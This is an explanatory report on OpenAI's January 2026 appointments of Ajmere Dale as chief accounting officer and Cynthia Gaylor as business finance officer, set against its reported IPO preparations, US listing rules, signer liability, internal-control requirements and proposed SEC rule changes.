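# OpenAI's January 2026 finance hires, Ajmere Dale and Cynthia Gaylor, and its preparation for an IPO

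## Whom did OpenAI hire in January 2026, and what was it preparing for?

OpenAI announced two senior finance appointments in late January 2026. Ajmere Dale, from the payments company Block, would become chief accounting officer. Cynthia Gaylor, a former finance chief of the software companies DocuSign and Pivotal, became business finance officer for "corporate". Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, for the fourth quarter of the year.

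Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, announced the hires on LinkedIn. Dale would lead accounting and financial operations. *OpenAI digs in on a fundamental disconnect in new research* (Estrada, 2026) listed Gaylor's responsibilities as corporate finance, long-range planning, capital strategy, special situations (usually one-off or unusual deals) and investor relations, which gives shareholders, prospective investors and analysts information about a company's finances.

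Block gave the first public sign of the move on Friday 23 January, when it reported Dale's resignation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share offerings and public companies' disclosures. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives 26 February as the effective date and "to pursue another opportunity" as the only reason, and does not mention OpenAI. Friar announced that Dale was joining OpenAI the following Tuesday, 27 January. That date rests on Estrada, who wrote in a newsletter Fortune published early on Wednesday the 28th that Friar had made the announcement "yesterday". (Friar's LinkedIn post on the Monday was a separate one, about the World Economic Forum in Davos.) Dale therefore had about a month left at Block when the Journal's report came out on Thursday 29 January, and is very unlikely to have started on OpenAI's books before the end of February.

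As a listed company, Block had to tell the SEC that its principal accounting officer was leaving. OpenAI was private and had no such duty, which is why its side of the move was recorded in a LinkedIn post rather than a legal filing.

### What OpenAI announced and what unnamed people told the Journal

OpenAI had said very little publicly about a listing. In the passage Estrada quoted from her post, Friar wrote about growth, describing the finance organization as "rolling right now" and working at "immense scale". A week earlier she had told Fox's Maria Bartiromo, "An IPO isn't off the table; it's a question of when." The company had sounded less open to the idea in October 2025. When Reuters reported that month that OpenAI might file for an IPO in the second half of 2026, at a value of up to $1 trillion, a spokesperson replied that "An IPO is not our focus", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI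 May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025).

Sam Altman, the chief executive, sounded less keen than Friar. On a podcast in December, Altman put his excitement about being a public company's chief executive at "0%", then said he was excited in some ways for OpenAI to be public, though it could also be "really annoying" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* combined the two answers and omitted the "0%", which makes Altman seem mildly pleased at the prospect of the job.

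The Journal attributed the fourth-quarter date to unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* includes what appears to be the opening of the Journal's article, which cites "people familiar with the matter" on both the groundwork for a fourth-quarter listing and informal talks with Wall Street banks. The sentence about the talks also mentions the growth of the finance team, with Dale and Gaylor as examples, but their hiring was already public. The passage doesn't quite say that OpenAI hired them because of the listing plans. A day later, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* that OpenAI had hired finance executives "to prepare for the listing", and credited this to the Journal. That may well be true, but it is a stronger claim than the opening passage makes. OpenAI did not immediately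 respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The main news in the Journal's report was the earlier date. Reuters had reported in October that Friar was eyeing a listing in 2027, with a filing in late 2026, whereas the Journal put the listing itself in 2026. The intention to list looks well supported, since two news organizations reported it three months apart and Friar had all but confirmed it on television. The evidence for the quarter is much weaker, and the Journal itself cautioned that a listing by the end of the year would be difficult. According to PYMNTS's summary, the obstacles the Journal listed included competition from Google in OpenAI's main consumer business and a coming trial in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was seeking up to $134 billion in damages. Oninvest's *Developer ChatGPT is rushing to IPO in 2026 ahead of Antrophic* also lists a recent management reshuffle.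 The two appointments fit a listing in either 2026 or 2027.

### How a US listing runs

Most of the work of an IPO happens before the public sees anything. The company first organizes its records of who owns which shares, what it has promised to lenders and partners, and which contracts matter. It also needs financial statements that an outside auditor has examined under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors of US listed companies. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a legal guide, puts both tasks before any filing.

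The company then drafts a registration statement on Form S-1. The SEC's Regulation S-X governs the financial statements, and Regulation S-K governs everything else in it, such as the description of the business and its risks. The company must also add any other information needed to keep the disclosures from misleading readers.

The first version usually goes in as a confidential submission, a draft that SEC staff review in private. All companies have had this option since 2017, and the SEC widened it in March 2025. It lets a company find out what the regulator objects to, and drop the plan if it chooses, before competitors have read its accounts. The staff reply in writing and may ask for an explanation, a correction or more disclosure. The company then answers and amends its draft, often more than once. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, the first comments take about 30 days, or longer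 for a complicated business. The staff also check the draft against the company's website and press coverage, which in OpenAI's case includes many public statements by its executives.

The company must publish the S-1 and its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before the road show, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The road show is a series of meetings in which executives present the company to large investors, and the banks running the sale collect orders from them. The SEC releases its letters to and from the company no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* (2025), so the first buyers decide before they can read them.

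Once the company has resolved the staff's comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration "effective". It may not sell any shares until the SEC does so, according to the SEC's *Going Public*. The company and its banks usually set the price the evening before trading starts, based on orders from the road show.

If OpenAI wanted to meet the Journal's date with a first trade on 1 December 2026, and allowed ten days for the road show, it would have had to publish its S-1 by about 6 November. Assuming three months for the SEC's review, which is not long for a company this complicated, it would have had to submit the confidential draft, with audited accounts, by early August. That would have left Dale a little over five months after leaving Block. OpenAI filed its paperwork in June, according to *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (Axios, 2026). But by November its president, Greg Brockman,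 expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

Companies usually go public to raise money. A listing also gives employees and early investors a market in which to sell their shares, and Nolan suggested that this prospect could help OpenAI keep staff whom rivals might otherwise lure away. According to Oninvest's summary of the Journal's report, investors had begun to ask how OpenAI would pay for chip and data-center deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and an IPO could help restore their confidence. It could also weaken that confidence, because OpenAI would have to disclose its losses as well as its growth.

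Once listed, OpenAI would have to file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, and "current" reports when something important happens in between (Block reported Dale's resignation in one of these). The quarterly requirement may change. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the SEC was pushing to let companies report twice a year instead, despite objections from groups representing investment advisers and analysts. Either way, OpenAI would have to disclose how fast it spends its cash. Nolan expected it would also have to say more about the risks of its products, at a time when it faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbot had caused psychological harm.

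### The finance team that Dale and Gaylor joined

Friar had taken companies public before joining OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) announced Friar's appointment as chief financial officer in June 2024. According to the biography on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Sarah Friar* page, Friar was finance chief of Square, now Block, when it listed in 2015, and later ran the neighborhood network Nextdoor, which listed in 2021. Dale had worked under Friar at Square. OpenAI therefore had a finance chief with experience of two listings about eighteen months before the Journal's report, and the January hires added to that experience.

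The other recent arrival was Mike Liberatore, whose earlier appointment explains Gaylor's odd title. Liberatore spent nine years at Airbnb and then about four months as finance chief of xAI, Musk's AI company, where they helped raise $10 billion. In September 2025 they joined OpenAI as business finance officer for AI infrastructure. A spokesperson told CFO Dive that Liberatore would report to Friar and support the team expanding OpenAI's access to computing power. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025) described the job as overseeing billions of dollars of infrastructure spending, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires ex-xAI CFO Mike Liberatore* reported that Liberatore would work alongside Brockman's team, which handles the contracts.

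A business finance officer at OpenAI is something like a finance chief for one area, under the chief financial officer. Liberatore's area was data centers and chips, and Gaylor's was "corporate", meaning the finances of the company as a whole. At many companies the chief financial officer handles capital raising and investor relations directly, so Gaylor's role included much of what outsiders would think of as the finance chief's own job.

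The amount of spending in Liberatore's area may also explain why OpenAI would want to divide the work. CFO Dive cited a Journal report that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, or about $60 billion a year. That is around three times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and Oracle was only one of its suppliers.

### OpenAI's money in January 2026

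Investors had valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in its most recent completed share sale. In *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, Estrada (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, citing a blog post that Friar had published on 18 January. Companies generally calculate annual recurring revenue by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a company that tripled in twelve months, the result will be well above audited revenue for the calendar year. Estrada's newsletter the next morning gave the same numbers as plain revenue. The distinction matters much more in an S-1, the registration statement a company files before an IPO, than in a newsletter.

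OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2030. Nolan reported that the company had committed $1.4 trillion to data centers by 2033 but had raised about $64 billion in total. Nolan also cited an HSBC projection that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030 even if its revenue reached $213 billion.

OpenAI was raising money privately while it prepared for an IPO. The Journal's sources spoke of a round of more than $100 billion that could value the company at $830 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was discussing about $30 billion of that and Amazon up to $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. Nvidia and Microsoft were also in talks, according to Oninvest's summary. None of this was settled in January. Even the full amount would cover only about half of the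 funding gap HSBC had estimated, and Nolan expected an IPO in addition to the round. The Journal's sources thought the round could take most of 2026, in which case Gaylor would be courting private investors while preparing for the IPO.

According to the Journal, OpenAI was hurrying because its executives privately worried that Anthropic, the rival AI company that makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI executives, would list first. Anthropic had told financial partners that it was open to an IPO by the end of 2026, and it was hiring finance staff of its own. It had also told investors that it expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. Nolan reasoned that because few listed companies are purely AI businesses, the first of the two to list could absorb much of the waiting demand, especially from small investors. Axios pointed out in June that going second could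 also have an advantage, because if Anthropic published its accounts first, OpenAI could study them and adjust its own disclosures before making them public.

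## Who is Ajmere Dale, and what must a chief accounting officer do before a listing?

OpenAI hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer (CAO), the executive who runs a company's accounting and financial reporting, usually under the chief financial officer. Dale ran the accounts of a listed company for nearly ten years, but there is no public record of him taking a company through an IPO. Before a listing, a CAO has to build the parts of the reporting process that don't exist yet, whereas much of the job afterward is repeating that process on schedule.

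### SolarCity and Square

Square (2016), as Block was then called, announced Dale's arrival as chief accounting officer (CAO) on 29 August 2016. The notice lists a master's degree in electrical and electronic engineering from Imperial College London, membership of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and one previous job, as vice president and corporate controller of SolarCity, which installed solar panels. A controller keeps the ledgers and produces the accounts, so CAO was a normal next step.

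SolarCity went public in December 2012. If Dale was already there, he worked in its accounting department during an IPO, which would be directly relevant experience for OpenAI. But the notice gives no dates for the job, so it would take better evidence to show that he worked on the listing.

In October 2015, Square expected to go public before the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Square hires Yahoo exec Jacqueline Reses* (2015). The exhibit list in Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, dates the registration papers to October and November 2015, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Dale arrived nine months later, so Friar worked on the Square IPO but Dale did not.

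When Dale joined, Square still had to make its first report on its own financial controls, which a newly listed US company does not have to do until its second annual report. For Square that was the report for 2016, so he arrived about four months before the date when its managers had to judge whether the controls worked. Preparing for that judgment is probably the part of his record closest to what OpenAI needed, although other people must have begun the work before he arrived in August.

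The exhibit list also shows how quickly the company finished its accounts. Square filed its annual report for 2015, the last before Dale, 70 days after the end of the year. The list gives filing dates for four later reports, those for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which took between 53 and 57 days. In each of those four years, the department met the 60-day deadline for large companies with a few days to spare. This doesn't prove that Dale made the department faster, because Square's deadline for the 2015 report had been 90 days.

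The accounts also became harder to produce. Square handled card payments when it listed. By 2025 Block was also making consumer loans, selling bitcoin and running a music-streaming service, and it reported gross profit of $10.4 billion. Its financial statements and notes for that year fill about 60 pages. On the cover, Block ticked the box confirming that its auditor had reported on its controls, and did not tick the one for statements that correct an earlier error. That is a good sign for Dale's last year, but it doesn't cover earlier years.

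### The exit from Block

Dale resigned at an awkward time, while Block was closing its 2025 accounts. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 January to announce his resignation, gives 21 January as the date of the earliest event it covers. He probably gave notice that day, about three weeks into the year-end close. He stayed until 26 February, when he signed the annual report as principal accounting officer, the legal designation for the person who signs a company's SEC filings as responsible for the accounts. Dale and Block probably chose that date so that he could finish the report.

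Amrita Ahuja, already Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, became interim principal accounting officer while the company searched for a permanent replacement. The law requires someone to hold this position, but that person may also sign as chief financial officer. OpenAI could therefore have filed for an IPO with Friar signing as head of both finance and accounting, but it needed a chief accounting officer because of the amount of work.

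### Closing the books and writing the rules

The most basic part of that work is closing the books. At the end of each month and quarter, the accounting staff add up what the company has billed and what it owes, and estimate the bills that haven't arrived. They check the ledgers against bank statements and suppliers' records, and cancel out transactions between the company's own subsidiaries. A private company can take its time over this. If it makes a mistake in March's accounts, it can often correct it in April, telling only its board and lenders.

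A listed company must file its annual and quarterly reports by deadlines that depend on its public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) describes the existing rules and proposes to change them. A company with a float of $700 million or more must file its annual report within 60 days of the end of its fiscal year and its quarterly reports within 40 days of the end of the quarter. The smallest companies get 90 and 45 days. The shorter deadlines apply only once a company has been reporting for twelve months and has filed one annual report, so OpenAI would have 90 days for its first annual report and 60 for the next.

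The CAO also writes the company's accounting policies, which set out how general accounting rules apply to its particular contracts. These policies can greatly affect reported revenue. For example, suppose Block buys bitcoin for $98 and sells it to a customer for $100. Its revenue is $100 if it counts as the seller, but only $2 if it counts as an agent that arranged the sale. The profit is $2 either way. Block records the full price, which is one reason investors tend to judge it by gross profit instead of revenue.

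For each such question, the CAO's staff usually write a memo that cites the accounting standard, applies it to the contract and justifies the answer. The auditor then challenges the memo but cannot write it, because independence rules bar accounting firms from keeping the books they audit. A private company that has relied informally on its auditor for hard questions has to hire people who can answer them.

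### Producing accounts that the SEC will accept

An ordinary company going public must include three years of audited income and cash-flow statements in its Form S-1. Private companies often have audited accounts already, but the auditor must have followed the standards for listed companies and may need to do more work on old years. The accounts also need information that private companies can leave out, such as earnings per share and results for each segment. The segments must follow the way the company's top decision-maker reviews performance, so the company can't simply choose the most flattering ones. Block reports Square and Cash App separately for this reason.

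If OpenAI had listed in the fourth quarter of 2026, the three years would have been 2023, 2024 and 2025, all of which ended before Dale left Block. He would have had to satisfy himself about contracts he didn't negotiate and entries he didn't supervise, some of them from when OpenAI was much smaller. A listing after mid-February 2027 would replace 2023 with 2026, because the SEC does not accept an IPO on accounts that are more than about a year and 45 days old. Dale would then have run most of the accounting for one of the three years.

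When SEC staff comment on the accounting in a draft, the CAO usually drafts the answers. These exchanges can change the reported numbers substantially. Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for restaurants and shops, filed its S-1 in June 2011 with 2010 revenue of $713.4 million. That figure included everything customers paid, even the large share Groupon passed on to merchants. After questions from the SEC, Groupon amended the filing in September to count only what it kept, and 2010 revenue fell to $312.9 million. Because the original filing was public, prospective investors saw the correction. Confidential review would have kept the first version private during the discussions with the SEC.

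### Who signs, and what they risk

Section 6 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires signatures on a registration statement from the company, its principal executive officer, its principal financial officer, its "comptroller or principal accounting officer", and a majority of its board. At OpenAI, Sam Altman, Friar and most of the directors would sign. Dale would also sign, assuming OpenAI follows the usual practice of designating its CAO as principal accounting officer.

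Section 11 of the same act lets people who bought the shares sue everyone who signed the registration statement if it contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect. They can also sue the directors, the banks that sold the offering, and the auditor for the accounts it certified. Buyers don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them or, generally, that they read the document. But they must show that their shares came from that registration statement, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack.

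A buyer who paid $50 in the IPO and sold at $30 before suing could claim $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants can prove had another cause. The company has almost no defense once a court finds a material error, but an individual signer can avoid liability by proving that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements were true. For the sections that an auditor has certified, he only has to prove that he did not believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

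The leading case, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), suggests that this gives an accounting chief little protection, even though the chief's main responsibility is the part the auditor certifies. The case, in a federal court in New York, concerned a builder of bowling alleys that had sold bonds to the public and gone bankrupt the next year. Its controller was not a director, but he had signed the registration statement. The court accepted that he may not have known about every error, but rejected his defense, even for the audited figures, because he knew the company's books and so had reason to doubt some of what the company was telling investors. A good accounting chief will know the books better than anyone, and so will find it hardest to claim ignorance.

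In practice, insurance and the company usually pay. Block's exhibit list includes an indemnification agreement with each of its directors and executive officers, filed two weeks before its IPO. The SEC has long taken the view that such promises are unenforceable for liability under the Securities Act, which makes the insurance more important. Personal ruin is rare, but section 11 may be most useful because it gives an executive who could in theory owe the whole loss a strong reason to refuse to sign until the accounts are right.

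The SEC does not require signatures on a confidential draft registration, and section 11 liability applies only once the final registration takes effect. OpenAI's confidential submission in June 2026 therefore did not make Dale liable under section 11.

After the listing, the CAO signs the annual report but does not personally certify it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires separate certifications from the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, covering both the accounts and the controls. Jack Dorsey and Ahuja, respectively, signed these for Block's 2025 report. At OpenAI, Altman and Friar would sign them, relying heavily on the work of Dale's staff.

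### Building controls, and finding out that they don't work

Internal control over financial reporting means the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. Most of them are routine. For example, one employee enters a new supplier and another approves the payment. An engineer who can change the billing software can't also change the ledger. Someone compares the month's revenue with the cash that came in, asks about any gap, and keeps a record of the check.

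To build a system of controls, the accounting staff trace each kind of transaction from the contract to the financial statements, mark each point where an error could get in, and assign a check to it. Then they test the checks. For example, they might pull 25 payments and look for evidence that the right person approved every one. Testing makes the process slow. A company can write a new control in an afternoon, but if the control operates once a quarter, it takes half a year to see it work twice. Testing is harder still at a fast-growing company, because its products and contracts change in the meantime.

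When a check fails, the company has to grade the failure. The most serious grade is a material weakness, a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go undetected. The accounts can still be correct in a year when the company reports a material weakness, either because the auditor caught the mistakes or because there weren't any.

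A company must disclose such weaknesses in its S-1, but it can still go public. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, disclosed several in the S-1 for its March 2025 listing, and investors bought the shares anyway. It had inadequate controls over who could access or change its financial software, and too few qualified accounting staff. It also had not separated duties enough, so one person might both make an entry and approve it.

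Groupon listed in November 2011 and disclosed a material weakness in the way it closed its books in March 2012, when it had to revise the results it had announced for its first quarter as a public company. It had begun selling more expensive vouchers, which customers returned more often, and it hadn't set aside enough for the refunds. The revision cut the quarter's revenue by $14.3 million and its operating income by $30 million. Groupon hired more accounting staff and brought in outside accountants, and said in its 2012 annual report, published in February 2013, that it had fixed the weakness. The repair took most of a year, and Groupon's operations were much simpler than OpenAI's.

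### Why OpenAI can't use the lighter rules

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine that assessment and give its own opinion. The auditor's report is more expensive and harder to satisfy, but one benefit, as the SEC acknowledges, is that the auditor may find a material weakness that management missed or described too mildly.

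In 2012 Congress eased the rules for smaller companies going public by creating a category called the "emerging growth company". A company in this category can go public with two years of audited accounts instead of three, omit the auditor's report on controls for up to five years, and disclose less about executive pay. To qualify, it must have had revenue below $1.235 billion in its last full financial year.

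The figure Friar gave for OpenAI's 2025 annual recurring revenue was about 16 times that limit. Audited revenue would be lower, but no plausible adjustment would bring it close to $1.235 billion. By Friar's figures, OpenAI had almost certainly passed the limit by 2024. It therefore needs three years of accounts under the existing rules and gets only the short grace period that every new company has.

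That grace period runs until the second annual report. If OpenAI had listed on 1 December 2026, its first annual report, for 2026, would have needed no report on controls. The second, for 2027, would have needed assessments of the controls by both management and the auditor. Dale therefore has one deadline at the IPO and another at the end of the following year, when the controls have to pass an auditor's test. The testing has to start well before then.

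### The SEC's proposal to give every company five years

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to loosen these rules. Most companies with a public float of at least $75 million must currently obtain an auditor's report on their controls. The SEC would limit this requirement to "large accelerated filers" and raise the threshold for that group from $700 million to $2 billion. It estimates that the group would shrink from about 35% of companies to 19%, but would still account for 93.5% of the total public float.

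The important part for OpenAI is a waiting period. A company of any size would have to report for 60 months before it could become a large accelerated filer. OpenAI could list at a value of $1 trillion and still spend five years under rules that the SEC otherwise justifies as relief for smaller companies. The table shows how this would affect the date of its first compulsory auditor's report on controls, for two illustrative listing dates.

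| If OpenAI lists on | Existing rules | SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Early 2028 | Early 2032 |
| 1 July 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2033 |

Management would still have to publish its own assessment on the existing schedule. But OpenAI would have 90 days to file each annual report, and if the rule took effect in time, it could go public with two years of audited accounts. It could also leave risk factors out of its annual and quarterly reports, as small companies can now, though not out of the S-1. That would be a substantial omission for a company with enormous spending commitments and lawsuits over its products.

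The SEC mainly argues that the cost and complexity of the rules discourage companies from going public, and that new companies need time to adjust. It points to its experience with emerging growth companies, where it says a similar five-year period has generally not harmed investors. All of those companies had revenue below a set limit when they entered the category, so their record is reasonable evidence about companies of that size but not much evidence about one with revenue many times higher. The cost argument is also weak for OpenAI. Much of the cost of an auditor's report is fixed, so it burdens mainly small companies, and the fee would be negligible for OpenAI.

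The SEC seems to have seen the difficulty, because it asked the public whether the very largest new companies need 60 months at all and whether they should have to obtain the auditor's report sooner. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, opposed the proposal more broadly. He supports simplifying the categories but objects that about 81% of the companies the SEC analyzed could do without the auditor's report and disclose less (Georgiev, 2026). He argues that Congress designed the lighter rules to be temporary and end at fixed points, and that the proposal would make them the norm for any company below the new threshold. He also questions whether the SEC has the authority to do this without Congress, which suggests that a final rule could be challenged in court.

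Two other proposals would affect Dale's work. One would let more companies use Form S-3, a shorter registration form for selling more shares after an IPO, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*. The other, for half-yearly reporting, would give the accounting staff fewer public deadlines, but they would still need to close the books every month to run the business.

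At the end of October 2026, the five-year waiting period was still a proposal, so Dale could not rely on it. Even if the SEC adopts it, OpenAI could choose to have its auditor report on the controls. The SEC expects some companies to do this if investors value it, and investors in a very large, loss-making company with unusual contracts might well insist on it.

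## Who is Cynthia Gaylor, and what was she hired to run?

Cynthia Gaylor was finance chief of Pivotal, a software maker, when it went public in 2018. Dale seems to lack that IPO experience. At OpenAI she took charge of "corporate" finance, which covers long-range forecasts, raising money and dealing with investors. She was also finance chief of DocuSign in December 2021, when a disappointing forecast cut its share price by 42% in a day.

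### Eighteen years in banking

Gaylor started on a trading floor in New York and then became an investment banker for technology companies, she said in *What Does it Take to be a Modern CFO?*, an interview on Docusign's blog. She worked at Hambrecht & Quist, a San Francisco bank that specialized in technology, and at JP Morgan before joining Morgan Stanley in March 2006.

By 2013 she was a managing director there. McGee's *Twitter Hires New Corporate Development Chief With IPO Background* quoted her LinkedIn profile that year. The profile named ten companies whose deals she had advised on. Nine of them, including Facebook, Workday and ServiceNow, went public between May 2011 and October 2012. The profile didn't specify the deals, so some may have been later sales of shares or bonds. But Quartz's *Hiring a banker says more about Twitter’s desire for deals* credited her with helping to take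 Facebook and LinkedIn public.

She also advised on acquisitions, including Amazon's $880 million purchase of the shoe retailer Zappos. Her acquisitions work got her the job at Twitter.

### Did Gaylor help take Twitter public?

Twitter went public in November 2013, selling 70 million shares at $26 each, according to its *Prospectus Filed Pursuant to Rule 424(b)(4)* (2013). Gaylor ran corporate development there at the time, the department that buys other companies. Other people seem to have run the IPO.

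Some reporters linked her to an IPO from the start. When Twitter announced her appointment on 2 May 2013, The Next Web's *Twitter hires Cynthia Gaylor of Morgan Stanley to run its corporate development* (2013) described the company as "on road to IPO". Gaylor's first tweet, quoted in The Register's *Twitter snaps up ex-banker IPO expert* (2013), said she would be "focusing on M&A + strategy". A few days later, Primack (2013), in *Twitter banker hire isn’t about IPO*, cited unnamed sources who said Twitter had been recruiting for the post since the previous summer and had first looked for people already working in corporate development rather than bankers.

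Gaylor also had little time to work on Twitter's draft registration statement. Goldman Sachs began helping Twitter write it in May, according to Fox Business' *Twitter's No.1 IPO Goal*. Gaylor started in June, according to the dates Pivotal later gave the SEC. She had been there for six weeks at most when Twitter submitted the draft on 12 July, the date given in Quartz's *Here are the secret memos Twitter and the SEC swapped this summer* (2013). In that draft, Twitter listed its executive officers as of 30 June, and she wasn't among them. Fox Business named three people who planned the IPO: Mike Gupta, the finance chief; Nils Erdmann, the director of investor relations; and Anthony Noto, the lead banker at Goldman.

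Gaylor came closest to claiming a part in Twitter's IPO in the Docusign interview, where she said that "we were about to take Twitter public" when the Twitter job came up. By "we" she meant Morgan Stanley, but Twitter chose Goldman to lead the IPO and gave Morgan Stanley a smaller role. When she described her work at Twitter, she talked about buying more than a dozen companies and making them work within the business.

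Gaylor probably contributed something to Twitter's IPO. In September 2013 Twitter agreed to buy MoPub, an advertising company, and it had to describe the deal in its S-1. The head of corporate development would normally help with that. Gaylor worked at Twitter during its IPO and had worked on other IPOs as a banker, but there's no good evidence that she led Twitter's.

### The Pivotal IPO

Gaylor left Twitter in October 2014 and advised companies independently until May 2016, when she took her first job as a finance chief, at Pivotal. Pivotal sold tools that large companies used to write and run their own software. Its shares began trading less than two years after she joined.

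Pivotal submitted its confidential draft on 15 December 2017. The cover of that draft, Pivotal Software's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), named two banks, Morgan Stanley and Goldman, and left the number of shares blank. The company published its S-1 on 23 March 2018, priced its shares at $15 on 19 April and began trading the next day, about four months after the first submission.

By 18 April there were 15 banks on the cover of Pivotal Software's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2018), and an existing shareholder, General Electric, had decided to sell some of its stake. Dell Technologies, the majority owner, hadn't sold any shares, but its holding had halved from about 351 million shares to 175.5 million because Pivotal had merged every two shares into one. This doubles the price of a share without changing the value of the company.

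Pivotal also gave the banks an option to buy 5.55 million extra shares, 15% of the basic offering. Banks usually sell these extra shares at the start. If the price rises, they use the option to get the shares from the company. If it falls, they buy them in the market instead, which supports the price. Pivotal's banks used the whole option, so the sums were:

| Seller | Shares | Amount at $15 a share |
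|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, basic offering | 33,117,000 | $496.8 million |
| Pivotal, banks' option | 5,550,000 | $83.3 million |
| General Electric | 3,883,000 | $58.2 million |
| Total | 42,550,000 | $638.3 million |

Pivotal therefore raised about $580 million before the banks' fees. General Electric kept the proceeds from its own shares.

Pivotal's IPO went smoothly, but the company struggled afterward. In June 2019 it cut its revenue forecast for the year, and its shares fell by about 41% in a day. In August VMware, another software company that Dell controlled, agreed to buy it. VMware paid public shareholders $15 a share in cash and paid Dell less per share, in VMware stock. The average price was $11.71 a share, which valued the business at about $2.7 billion after subtracting its cash. Investors who had bought in the IPO and held on got back only what they had paid, 20 months later.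 Some shareholders asked a Delaware court to decide what their shares had been worth, and in 2023 it valued them at $20 each.

Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which Gaylor later advised, credits her with leading Pivotal's IPO and helping the company quadruple its revenues. Subscription revenue did roughly quadruple, from $95 million in the year before she arrived to about $401 million in the year to February 2019. Total revenue a little more than doubled over the same period, from $281 million to about $657 million. Subscriptions mattered most to investors because Pivotal was moving away from consulting.

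Gaylor has handled the steps of an IPO before, including the SEC's comments, the road show and the first results as a listed company, but Pivotal was much smaller than OpenAI. At $15 a share it was worth about $3.8 billion, less than half of one percent of the $830 billion that investors were discussing for OpenAI in January 2026. Pivotal also qualified for the lighter rules for emerging growth companies. Dell was to hold about 96% of the votes after the IPO, so new shareholders would have little say in how the company was run. At OpenAI, Gaylor would have to explain a more complicated structure, in which a nonprofit foundation controls the business.

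### DocuSign's board, then its finance department

While still at Pivotal, Gaylor joined the board and audit committee of DocuSign, which sells electronic signature software. DocuSign (2018) announced the appointment on 6 December 2018, and she later became the committee's chair. DocuSign began trading on 27 April 2018, a week after Pivotal, though some coverage of her move to OpenAI dates its IPO to 2017. She had no role in DocuSign's IPO because she was working on Pivotal's.

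Gaylor's committee work is still relevant to OpenAI. An audit committee hires and oversees the outside auditor and hears about any weaknesses in the company's controls. DocuSign first had to assess its controls in its annual report for the year to January 2020. Gaylor was on the committee throughout that year, so she saw as a director the kind of assessment that Dale would have to pass at OpenAI.

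Gaylor became DocuSign's finance chief in September 2020, when the pandemic was causing a boom in demand for electronic signatures. Her department covered accounting, tax, investor relations, acquisitions and internal audit, among other things, according to the pension fund's biography. OpenAI has split roughly the same duties between Dale, Gaylor and others under Friar, so her new job is narrower than her old one, though at a much larger company.

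DocuSign (2023) named her successor in May 2023, and she stayed until after the next quarterly results. Zonebourse's *Cynthia Gaylor* gives 15 June 2023 as her last day. She then became a senior adviser to Ontario Teachers', one of Canada's largest pension funds and the kind of institution that buys large stakes in private companies and IPOs. OpenAI hired her about two and a half years after she left DocuSign.

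### Forecasting how much money OpenAI will need

The long-range plan is the basis for the rest of Gaylor's job. The finance staff estimate how many people will use the products, how many of them will pay, and how much computing power that use will require. They subtract the costs from the revenue for each year and add up the shortfalls to get the amount the company has to raise.

OpenAI's future revenue depends heavily on its growth rate. If annual revenue starts at $20 billion, roughly its level at the end of 2025, and doubles every year, it reaches $160 billion after three years. If it grows by 60% a year, which would still be exceptional, it reaches about $82 billion, a difference of $78 billion in the third year alone. OpenAI has to sign data center contracts long before it knows how fast revenue will grow, so its plan needs several versions and a list of spending it could delay or cancel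 in the worse ones.

The next choice is between selling shares and borrowing. If OpenAI raised $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $830 billion, including the new money, they would own about 12% of the company, and OpenAI would never have to repay them. If it borrowed the same amount at 8%, its existing owners would keep their stakes, but it would owe $8 billion a year in interest, or 40% of that $20 billion in revenue. A company that is losing money can't safely carry much debt of this kind, because it has to borrow more or sell shares to pay the interest.

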